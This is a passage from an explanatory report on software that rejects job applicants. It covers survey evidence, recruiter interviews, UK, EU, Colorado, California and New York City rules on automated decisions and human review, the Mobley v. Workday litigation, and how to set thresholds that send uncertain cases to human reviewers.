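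Most of the US surveys come from companies that help people write CVs. These companies have an interest in the result, because job seekers who fear that software will reject their applications have more reason to pay for help. Resume Builder's *7 in 10 Companies Will Use AI in Hiring in 2025*, from October 2024, is often quoted. Two surveys for 2026, MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* and one by Resume Genius, reached very different results. Bramwell (2026) summarises the Resume Genius survey in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. The table also includes an August 2025 survey covered by HR Dive and CPA Practice Advisor.

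| Survey | Who answered | What they said about rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Resume Builder, October 2024 | 948 US business leaders | 21% let AI reject at every stage without human review, and another 50% only at CV screening |
| HR Dive and CPA Practice Advisor, August 2025 | Nearly 1,400 US workers | 35% use AI to reject at any stage, and another 39% only at the start |
| Zinc, in The Global Recruiter, October 2025 | 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals | 37% automate rejections entirely |
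| Resume Genius, in Bramwell, March 2026 | 1,000 US hiring managers | 6% let AI advance or reject people with limited human review, and another 19% let it screen some out by rules that people set |
| MyPerfectResume, March 2026 | 1,000 US HR employees | 65% say AI rejects applicants before a person sees them |

The August 2025 survey's percentages cover only companies that use AI, and Resume Builder's seem to as well. About half of the companies in Resume Builder's survey used AI for hiring, so if its percentages cover only those companies, the 21% is about 11% of all companies, and the 71% that let AI reject applicants at one or more stages is about 36%. The 36% is close to the UK figure, but the survey questions differ too much for a meaningful comparison.

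The two 2026 surveys are harder to reconcile. Both polled 1,000 US respondents through Pollfish and published results at about the same time. Yet 65% of respondents in one said AI rejected people before a human saw them, while at most 25% in the other said anything similar. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Resume Genius offered the answer that AI ranks or recommends candidates "but humans make all final hiring decisions", and 32% chose it. A respondent could truthfully choose that answer even if their company's software discards half the applications before a manager interviews the rest.

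MyPerfectResume's survey instead asked what share of applicants AI rejected. For 26% of respondents, the share was between 1% and 25%. Some of these employers may only be filtering out people without the right to work, which the ICO would not count as a decision. A stricter count of employers that use AI to reject applicants would include only the 39% whose AI rejects more than a quarter of them. Respondents were also unsure about the results, with 47% saying AI might have filtered out people they would have advanced. This shows that employers are worried, but it is weak evidence of how well the tools work, since employers rarely see the people their software removed.

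News reports on the same survey describe its answers differently. CPA Practice Advisor counts the 35% among companies that let AI reject candidates "without human review". HR Dive writes that they reject candidates "based on AI recommendations", but a person might have reviewed those recommendations first. An employer that "automates rejections entirely" may let software choose whom to reject, or may only let it send the emails after a recruiter has chosen.

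All these surveys also rely on employers to say whether a person reviews rejections. The ICO found that employers are often wrong about this, and better wording would not fix that. The company in the red, amber and green case, for example, would have answered that its managers decide. The survey figures could be too high because they include simple filters and automatic emails, or too low because they miss rejections that managers approve without reading. The 2026 figures support only a rough estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of US employers let software reject at least some applicants.

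Tyler (2025), in *Three key trends in graduate recruitment this year*, reports that members of the Institute of Student Employers (ISE), a UK body for larger employers of graduates, very rarely use AI exclusively at any stage. The highest rate was 15%, for game-based assessments. This doesn't necessarily contradict the high estimates, because over half of them let automated systems fully manage some of their testing. An ordinary online test with a pass mark can reject people without AI and without anyone looking at their results. Tyler also reports that these employers received 140 applications per graduate vacancy, the most since the ISE began collecting the data in 1991. Reading them at three minutes each would take seven hours per vacancy.

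Older figures may also understate current practice. Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026), based on a June survey of 1,500 US hiring managers, found that 58% used AI to screen CVs and applications, up from 35% in 2025. The company warns that its questions changed somewhat between surveys, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the trend. More AI screening does not necessarily mean more automatic rejection, although it gives managers more scores to rely on.

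In a survey of 5,000 students and graduates, 95% believed that employers use AI to shortlist, according to Rea's *Students use AI to compete, yet oppose AI assessment* (2026). Rea, citing ISE data, calls its actual use in hiring minimal. Applicants are badly placed to judge whether AI rejected them. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,832 job seekers in five countries by the hiring-software company Greenhouse. At least four in five had received a rejection in the past year without speaking to anyone at the company, which could happen just as easily if a recruiter had read every CV carefully. About half (52%) wanted the law to require human review before a rejection when employers use AI in interviews.

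### Why recruiters feel in control

If software rejects so many applicants, interviews with recruiters help to explain why so many employers believe otherwise. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the US who had recently used generative AI in hiring. The interviews took place between September and December 2025, lasted about an hour each, and included questions about the person's most recent hire.

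Nearly all of them felt that they made the decisions. "I'm the deciding factor, right?" said one. But their accounts of daily work often did not fit this. One recruiter, whose company used an AI tool for first screening, described it as a time-saving filter and said there was no need to double-check whom it rejected, because it could be trusted. This recruiter decided only on the candidates the tool let through and had no part in rejecting the others.

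Another recruiter let an AI agent decide both whom to approve and whom to reject. The agent approved 15% of candidates, whom the recruiter would "almost blindly" move on to an interview. The recruiter still felt in control, as "the responsible one" who tells the bot what to do. But being responsible for a decision is different from influencing it, since an employer is also responsible for its automated rejections. The interviews may catch candidates the agent wrongly approved, but nothing in this account would catch those it wrongly rejected among the other 85%.

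AI also shaped decisions that recruiters made themselves. Surati and colleagues call it an "invisible architect", because recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring criteria, and to summarise what candidates had said. One recruiter passed AI summaries of interviews to the hiring manager and said that people very rarely went back to the transcripts. A recruitment director's team rated candidates against AI-generated criteria without noticing that one of them did not belong. The researchers report that this mistake led to inappropriate rankings.

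A recruiter could consider every candidate individually, as the ICO demands, and still reject somebody over a criterion that no person chose. Checking the criteria before applications arrive would take far less time than reading all the applications, and an error in the criteria affects every applicant.

Recruiters had limited control over whether to use AI. Some had instructions from their superiors to use it, including one whose company had set a goal of using AI more productively in the coming year. Others had lost the habit of working without it. One chief executive said of reading CVs by hand, "I'm not going to read that." A junior recruiter worried about losing the ability to do the job without ChatGPT. People in this position probably won't start reading the red files just because a policy requires it.

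The study covered only 22 people, so it cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited 19 of them by messaging 560 people on LinkedIn and found the other three through acquaintances and referrals. They did not watch anyone work or check whether the tools had rejected suitable people. The gap between felt and actual control is their interpretation of what recruiters said, and a recruiter who trusts a filter may be right to. Some participants were much more careful, and one did not trust AI at all for screening. But the interviews make the ICO's finding easier to believe, because they show how a recruiter can sincerely report making every decision while describing a process in which software makes many of them.

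Following the tool was not always a mistake either. The same chief executive had not wanted to hire one applicant, because a colleague already knew her. ChatGPT put her on the shortlist, she did very well on the take-home assessments, and the company hired her.

Recruiters who relied on their own judgment did not always use it well either. Several had become suspicious of applications that looked too good, since candidates can use AI to match a job description. One treated words in bold type as a sign that AI had written the CV. Others relied on gut instinct or on whether somebody would fit the company's culture, and one of them admitted that this left a lot of room for bias. If recruiters review low-scoring applications in the same way, they will arbitrarily reject some of the applicants whom AI would have rejected automatically.

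## When does the law treat a decision as automated, and what follows?

In the UK, data protection law lets an applicant rejected by software ask for a person to review the decision, but it gives no such right to an applicant whom a manager properly considered. Whether Colorado's new law applies depends on how far the software affected the outcome, so adding a manager does not by itself take a decision outside it. In the EU, whether one law applies depends on the person's role in the decision, and whether another applies depends on what the tool is for. An employer that uses the same tool in the same way in all three places could therefore have quite different obligations to its applicants in each.

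### The UK's choice between review and safeguards

The *Data protection and privacy* part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the UK's main data protection law, with new Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles came into force on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. The old article prohibited most fully automated decisions about people, but the new ones mostly allow them if the organisation provides safeguards.

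Article 22A covers a "significant decision", one with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, if it was taken without meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. This makes it harder for an employer to claim that a manager made the decision if the manager had little to go on except a personality score.

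For a decision of this kind, Article 22C requires the employer to give the applicant information about it and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An employer can therefore have a person consider each applicant before the decision, or let the software decide and offer human intervention afterwards to applicants who ask for it.

The second option usually takes much less staff time. If one in a hundred of the 9,900 unsuccessful applicants at the UK company with 100 places asked for human intervention, and each request took half an hour, the company would spend about 50 hours on the requests, compared with 495 hours reading every application. No person would look at the other 9,801 applications, and some of those applicants will have been suitable.

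Employers have less choice if a decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Article 22B then allows full automation only if the applicant explicitly consents, or if a contract or the law calls for the decision and using the data also serves a substantial public interest. Few employers could meet the public interest condition for ordinary recruitment.

The definition of meaningful human involvement is still partly open. Ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying whether a particular arrangement qualifies, which could settle unclear cases such as the ICO's amber candidates. The ICO opened a consultation on updated guidance on 31 March 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the ICO's position is that human involvement must be active and not tokenistic. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanied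 the draft in May, acknowledges evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently.

The 2025 Act also has separate rules for the police and the intelligence services. The police rules cover only decisions with an adverse effect, so they would not apply when software clears somebody. The intelligence services' rules exempt a decision if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", even if nobody uses that opportunity. If an employer sent rejections every Friday unless a recruiter stopped them, and no recruiter opened a file, the decisions would be exempt under this test but not under the one that applies to employers.

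### When a score is already a decision in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An employer relying on a contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

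In their 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection regulators accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need full automation to sift out irrelevant ones. The guidelines leave unclear whether a firm with 300 applicants could justify it too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment under which an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could also have made it. That would give the smaller firm a much stronger argument for automating.

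In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A person whom a bank had turned down for a loan wanted SCHUFA to explain the score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court reasoned that if SCHUFA were right, the applicant would be unable to get an explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, wouldn't count as having made a decision.

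The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal, and it did not need to find that a good score led to a loan. By the same reasoning, the red label in the ICO's red, amber and green example is probably a decision even though the green one isn't. The ruling also means that a vendor selling scores to employers in the EU may be making automated decisions itself, regardless of who its contracts name as the decision-maker. It does not bind UK courts, though the UK's duty to consider profiling suggests a similar approach.

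The EU's AI Act instead regulates the tool. Annex III lists AI intended for recruitment as high-risk, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. Article 6(3) exempts tools that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. But the exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people. Software that puts CVs into a standard format could qualify, but software that scores applicants almost certainly could not, even if a recruiter made the final choice.

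Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk tool to design it so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The employer must also monitor the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is being used on them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Neither article requires a person to consider each applicant, so an employer could comply with both and still leave thousands of applications unread. The employer would also have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies according to how each individual decision was made.

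### Colorado's test of influence

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It covers hiring and several other fields when a tool's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The definition does not address the role of a person involved in the decision (Byte Back, 2026).

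Before using such a tool, an employer must give notice, which can be a prominent public posting. The remaining duties apply only if the outcome is adverse, which includes not being selected. Within 30 days, the employer must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and explain the applicant's rights. The applicant can then correct wrong personal data and ask for a human review, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output.

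In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for how much human judgment makes a tool's influence trivial. Under Standard 1, an output's influence is trivial only if its effect on the outcome was incidental; it is not enough that other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, the influence can be trivial if independent information played a significantly larger role. Both standards presume influence when the output is about the applicant, the decision-maker saw it or received files that it had screened, and the decision agrees with it.

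Both standards give the same result for the red candidates. The manager saw the label and rejected the person without reviewing anything else of substance, so the presumption stands. The standards differ when the manager rejects an amber candidate after reading their answers closely. Under Standard 2, the employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the manager independently reviewed substantial information, understood it and had the authority to decide. Standard 1 requires something closer to proof that the label made no difference, such as a judgment the manager recorded before seeing the label. Few employers record judgments this way now, although doing so would be good evidence of independence.

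The department has since chosen Standard 2 in an interim draft of 6 October, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Byte Back had judged this version easier for businesses to escape. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the hearing on 26 October asked for more time and changes to the rules, while the privacy organisation EPIC and two other consumer groups urged the state to strengthen them. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January.

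The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) set strict requirements for reviews after a rejection. The reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The reviewer may not use an automated decision tool to help with the review. The employer has 45 days to answer and must keep timestamps and written reasons, which would make it easy to detect a review that took only ten seconds.

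But one of the draft's examples weakens this. A shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the customer asks for a review. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the credit score was below the threshold, and does not have to look at the underlying evidence. If a hiring tool gave someone with an unusual career a low score, an employer might try to use the same reasoning to confirm the score without reading the CV. That would be hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement to consider primary evidence. The draft does suggest looking at the applicant's evidence if the case is atypical or the tool used the wrong factors, so a rejected applicant would benefit from explaining why either applies.

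Litigation makes the start date less certain. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that a large AI developer (Elon Musk's xAI) sued over the 2024 law in April 2026 and that the US Justice Department joined in support. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the suit could delay the new law as well, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended. But the interim rules kept the January date, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave it as the deadline on 20 November.

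Even without a delay, enforcement may be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### California and New York City

California's rules on automated decision-making technology also start to bind employers on 1 January 2027, but they are much closer to the UK's. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they apply only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses its output without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The manager in the red, amber and green case would fail the second condition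 for most red candidates. The rules also leave out many small businesses and nonprofits that Colorado covers.

An employer covered by the California rules must tell applicants about the technology in advance and explain on request how it produced their result. In general, the employer must also let them opt out or appeal to a person. But in hiring, it need not offer either if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exception removes the right to human review for many of the tools that reject the most people. It also depends on the employer showing that the tool works, which selective labels make difficult.

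New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An independent auditor must have checked a covered tool within the past year by comparing how often it selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or how highly it scores them. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and give candidates ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. The law gives a rejected candidate no right to an explanation or a human review.

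### What depends on a rejection

The laws fall into no neat pattern on whether accepting someone creates the same duties as rejecting them.

| Law | What triggers it | Duties whatever the outcome | Duties only after an adverse decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, representations, human intervention, contest | None |
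| UK rules for the police | The same, but only if the effect is adverse | None | The same four safeguards, with exceptions |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with significant effects | A permitted ground; usually human intervention, a hearing and contest | None |
| EU AI Act | A tool intended for recruitment | Oversight, monitoring, logs, notice | An explanation on request |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Output that materially influences the decision | Notice | Explanation, correction of data, human review |
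| California | Technology that substantially replaces human decisions | Notice, access to information, opt-out or appeal with exceptions | None |
| New York City Local Law 144 | A tool that substantially assists or replaces discretion | Bias audit, published summary, notice | None |

The right to an explanation in the AI Act's row comes from Article 86, which applies when a person believes a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

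Colorado's law comes closest to giving more protection against a wrong rejection than a wrong acceptance. An employer there that automatically advanced its best applicants would owe them only the notice. A UK employer doing the same would formally owe them all four safeguards if advancing them counted as a significant decision. This should add little work, because hardly any applicants would contest being advanced.

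None of these laws deals directly with what happens when places are limited. If a tool has filled all 40 interview slots before a recruiter reads the other 960 files, the recruiter cannot change anyone's result, so under the UK test those 960 rejections are probably automated. In Colorado the state could argue that the tool constrained the decision, a kind of influence the Act lists. An employer that kept the tool's choices provisional until the recruiter had finished would be in a better position under both laws.

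### Does a human involvement test reward token review?

In the UK and California, an employer cannot legally avoid its duties by having a manager click "approve" 900 times, because a manager who considers nothing does not count as human involvement. But this rule is hard to enforce, since the employer usually makes the first judgment about its own process and applicants cannot see how long anyone spent on their files. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to had judged their own process too favourably.

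Strict limits on automated decisions can make token human review more attractive to employers, unless a regulator checks how people actually work. Under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, an employer without a permitted ground would have to stop automating these decisions, so it has a stronger reason to hide its automation. In the UK, the required safeguards cost relatively little, so an employer that understands the law has only a modest reason to do so.

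Local Law 144 shows the risk of letting employers decide whether the law covers their tools. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer could decide that its tool didn't influence decisions enough to be covered, without having to tell anyone.

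Colorado's presumption is a partial remedy because it makes the employer produce the evidence. Crenshaw objects that it "penalizes accuracy": a trained reviewer who agrees with the tool for independent reasons still falls under the presumption. He argues that this removes the incentive to have people review cases. Under the draft, agreement only shifts the burden of proof, so this problem is less serious than it would be if agreement settled the matter. An employer can show that its reviewers read the applications, which would be hard if they had only clicked.

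Standard 2 brings back some of the problem, because an employer can still avoid coverage by asserting that its managers independently reviewed "substantial" information, and the state would have to find out whether they did. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, wanted the threshold raised further, towards California's. Coverage would then depend again on human involvement, and so on the employer's own account of it.

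A better law would make notice and explanation depend on the tool's influence on the decision, as Colorado's mostly does, and use the human involvement test only to decide who is owed a fresh review. An employer could then no longer avoid telling applicants what its software did by having a manager click to approve the results. Applicants who knew what the software did could at least ask whether anyone had read their files.

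### Mobley v. Workday

Laws against discrimination apply to a rejection no matter how much people were involved, but automation can affect who is liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, unsuccessfully applied for more than a hundred jobs through software from the US company Workday. He sued Workday, which was not the employer for any of these jobs, and argued that its screening tools discriminated against him.

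In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that she found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates. The ruling relied heavily on how much authority the AI appeared to have. A spreadsheet vendor would not face this argument, but a vendor that advertises how much work its tool saves recruiters may be helping plaintiffs make it.

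In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for a collective action on age discrimination, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. The latest rulings also went mostly against Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that on 22 June 2026 the judge let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on age bias. That ruling lets applicants sue over a tool that disproportionately harms older people, even if nobody intended it to. None of these decisions establishes that the tools discriminated.

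Workday states that its AI does not reject candidates. This may be accurate and still tell an applicant very little, since the vendor in the red, amber and green case could have said the same. It also does not answer the age claim. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025) describes the collective as covering people who were allegedly denied employment "recommendations". The plaintiffs therefore don't have to show that the software sent anyone a rejection, and how Workday's customers treated the applicants the software didn't recommend may matter more.

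## Which cases should the machine decide, and which should go to a person?

Software that uses a single cut-off score rejects applicants who just miss it along with those at the very bottom, although it is much more likely to be wrong about the near misses. The usual alternative is to set two thresholds. The software rejects applicants who score below the lower one and accepts those who score above the upper one, and a person decides the cases in between, called the review band. This rule is easy for employers to apply, but they have to choose the thresholds based on how serious the mistakes are and how good the reviewers are.

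### Deriving the thresholds

Suppose the tool gives each applicant a probability p of being suitable. The employer can do three things with the file, and each has an expected cost:

- **Reject it automatically.** There is a probability p that this is a false rejection, which costs F, so the expected cost is p × F.
- **Accept it automatically.** There is a probability 1 − p that this is a false acceptance, which costs A, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × A.
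- **Send it to a reviewer who never errs.** This costs r, the price of the review, whatever p is.

Review is cheaper than automatic rejection when p is above r/F, and cheaper than automatic acceptance when p is below 1 − r/A. If r is 5, F is 100 and A is 50, these thresholds are 5/100 = 0.05 and 1 − 5/50 = 0.90.

The lower threshold means that the employer should be willing to read up to 20 files to find one suitable person, because a false rejection in this example costs 20 times as much as reading a file. If a review cost more than about 33, no file would be worth sending to a reviewer, and the employer would return to a single cut-off at one-third.

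F is the figure people are most likely to dispute. An employer that counts only its own loss might set F at 100, or much lower if it can easily find someone else. If the employer also counts the harm to the applicant and raises F to 500, the lower threshold falls to 0.01, and the employer should read up to 100 files to find one suitable person. A ban on automated rejection sets the lower threshold to 0, as if F were infinite. The formula doesn't determine whose losses to count, and an employer has little reason of its own to include the applicant's.

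The effect on workload depends on how the scores are spread. Take 1,000 applicants, 100 of them suitable, and suppose that the tool's probabilities are correct:

| Probability of being suitable | Applicants | Suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 400 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 150 | 12 |
| 0.12 | 100 | 12 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 21 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 |

At three minutes a file, the thresholds then give these results:

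| Assumptions | Review band | Rejected unread | Suitable people among them | Files a person reads | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 100 | 0.05 to 0.90 | 600 | 6 | 380 | 19 |
| F = 500 | 0.01 to 0.90 | 400 | 2 | 580 | 29 |
| Automated rejection banned | 0 to 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 980 | 49 |
| F = 100, reviewers recognise half of suitable applicants | 0.10 to 0.45 | 750 | 18 | 200 | 10 |

When the harm to applicants is counted, screening takes ten more hours and finds four more suitable people. The ban adds another 20 hours and finds two more. The ban therefore finds fewer suitable people per extra hour, but this calculation assumes that the scores are right, and protection against wrong scores is much of the reason for a ban. The calculation also treats A as fixed, although a false acceptance may take a place from a suitable applicant when places are limited.

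### When reviewers miss people too

The last row assumes worse reviewers, who recognise only half of the suitable applicants they read but make no other errors. Half is an invented figure, not a measurement of real reviewers. Sending them a file costs 5 for the review plus 50p for the suitable people they miss, while automatic rejection costs 100p. Review therefore costs less only when p is above 0.10, which doubles the lower threshold from 0.05.

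This result is awkward because the worse an employer's reviewers are, the more people its software may reject without anyone reading their applications. An employer could give recruiters no training and ten seconds per application, then cite their poor performance as a reason to automate.

The arithmetic is still correct, since reviewing an applicant with a 7% chance of being suitable costs 5 and prevents an expected loss of only 3.5. But it would be a mistake to treat the reviewers' performance as fixed, because the employer has a lot of control over it. Suppose that spending twice as long on each file made the reviewers perfect. Each review would cost 10 and the lower threshold would still be 0.10, so the software would reject the same 750 people. But the reviewers would find every suitable applicant in the band, and the total cost of reviews and mistakes would fall from 5,400 to 4,150.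 An employer should try to improve its reviewers before it uses their mistakes to justify a higher threshold.

When reviewers are poor, the upper threshold also falls, from 0.90 to 0.45. An applicant with a 70% chance of being suitable is better off if the tool accepts them than if their file goes to a reviewer who misses half of suitable people. An employer worried about false rejections could therefore respond to weak review by accepting more people automatically and leaving the lower threshold unchanged.

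Counting the applicant's loss affects the lower threshold more here than the quality of review does. The threshold is 0.02 when F is 500 and reviewers miss half the errors, compared with 0.05 when F is 100 and reviewers are perfect.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves a similar condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile only if the probability that the machine is right is below 1 − e − c/L, where e is the chance that an error remains after review, c is the cost of the review and L is the loss from an error. If that expression is zero or less, review is never worthwhile, however likely the machine is to be wrong. In the hiring example, this happens when reviewers recognise fewer than 15% of suitable applicants.

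### From the reject option to learning to defer

A "reject option" lets a classifier decline to decide when it is likely to be wrong. It does not mean rejecting an applicant. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes as a pair of thresholds, c and 1 − c, where c is the penalty for declining. If c is 0.2, the classifier decides only when its estimated probability for the positive class is below 0.2 or above 0.8. The hiring formulas give the same thresholds when both kinds of mistake have a penalty of 1.

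Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to decline to decide a case. The case may be ambiguous, because similar cases in the past turned out both ways, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. The two-threshold rule deals only with ambiguity. A former ship's officer applying for an office job might get a score of 0.02 just because the training data included no such CV, and the software would reject them unread. A screening system therefore needs a separate check that sends unfamiliar files to a person whatever their score.

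Files with too little information pose a similar problem. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested automated scoring of answers to job interview questions. One version scored each answer from 1 to 4 on three criteria, advanced those averaging at least 3, rejected those averaging 1.5 or less and deferred the rest. It decided 71.3% of 216 test answers and disagreed with the reference judgment on three of those (1.95%). Another version first classified the evidence on each criterion as positive, negative or insufficient. It decided 92.6% of the answers and disagreed on 4.5% of those.

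A language model wrote the answers and AI helped produce the reference judgments, so these percentages are weak evidence about real candidates. The distinction between negative and insufficient evidence is still useful. Someone who describes ignoring a customer's complaint has given evidence against themselves, while someone who gives a two-line answer has given hardly any evidence, but both can get the same low score.

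Asking the person with the short answer another question may help more than sending the case to a reviewer. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) presents a system of this kind for robots, which carry out an instruction, refuse it or ask the user about it. The thresholds come from a general formula by Yao that allows a different penalty for each combination of action and situation. Carrying out an unsafe instruction has by far the largest penalty, so when an instruction might be unsafe, the robot carries it out only if the probability that it is clear is above 18/19. When the instruction might instead be impossible, the threshold is only 2/3. An employer could likewise use the review band to ask applicants for missing information.

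People do not always decide better than the machine when it is uncertain. If a CV is vague, the recruiter may be guessing too. Since about 2018, researchers have developed "learning to defer", which trains a system to compare its own likely error with a person's and hand over the cases where the person should do better. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should Humans Step In?* that these methods typically hand over the whole case. Learning to defer requires records of what reviewers decided and what the right decision was. Employers usually have records of reviewers' decisions but rarely know which were right, so two thresholds are more practical for most of them.

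### Using limited review time

The formulas assume that the employer can buy as much review as it wants at a price of r, but most employers have a fixed number of recruiters. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) therefore start from the share of cases that people can review and look for the best pair of thresholds at that share.

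They simulated 10,000 cases with three different spreads of scores, tried 900 pairs of thresholds on each and repeated every simulation 100 times. They measured the results mainly with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of accepted cases that deserved it with the share of deserving cases that the system accepted. When half the scores clustered near 0 and half near 1, having people review 20% of cases gave an F1 of at most about 0.93. That spread of scores implies an F1 of about 0.88 with no review, so the reviews add roughly 0.05 at most.

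A small amount of human review removed most of the false acceptances, but false rejections fell more slowly. Each increase in review helped less than the one before. When most scores were low, as they are in hiring, the system needed much more review to perform as well.

Muric and Minton also applied the method to their company's record-matching software, where it gave an F1 score above 0.985 with people reviewing under 3% of pairs. They had no correct answers to check against, so they calculated that score from the software's own probabilities. All their results are best cases because they assume reviewers make no mistakes. F1 also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, so an employer that considers false rejections worse should use a measure that gives them more weight.

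Suppose the recruiter in the hiring example has ten hours, enough to read 200 of the 380 files in the band. A review prevents the largest expected loss when p is near one-third, so the recruiter should read all the files with a p of 0.30 or 0.70, and then 70 of the 100 with a p of 0.12. If the software rejects the rest, about 22 suitable people will be rejected without anyone reading their files, instead of six. In effect, the thresholds have moved to 0.12 and 0.76, which is where they would be if a review cost 12.

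If the thresholds for automatic decisions depend on how many files staff can review, a busy week can change who gets rejected, even though a mistake does as much harm as before. The employer could let the files wait instead, but it should decide in advance which to do. Lonkar proposes fixing both the review capacity and the highest acceptable error rate before testing the system. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the system should not make automatic decisions, and the organisation must not relax the limits after seeing the errors. This is stricter than most employers would like, but without such a rule they will gradually adjust the thresholds to suit the staff's workload.

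Reviewers could also save effort by judging only part of each file. Tan and colleagues tested this idea on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They divided a review into ten aspects, had language models score all ten, and looked for the few where a human opinion would help most in predicting the paper's average reviewer score. Their formula for choosing these aspects multiplies how much an aspect matters to the final score by how much of the human judgment cannot be predicted from the model's scores. A human opinion therefore adds little if a model is always too generous but ranks papers in the same order as people do.

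It was nearly enough for people to judge three aspects of the work: whether the evidence supports its claims, how original it is and how significant it is. Combining those judgments with GPT-5-mini's scores gave an average error of 0.475 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.481 for human judgments on all ten aspects and about 0.70 for the AI scores alone. Having people judge the aspects where they would probably disagree most with the AI worked considerably worse.

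These results are probably optimistic, because the "human" judgments on each aspect came from a language model that read the written reviews accompanying the scores. The researchers also don't claim to save reviewers time, since a reviewer still has to read the paper. A recruiter would also still have to read the CV, but could judge whether someone's experience is relevant and leave adding up the years to the tool.

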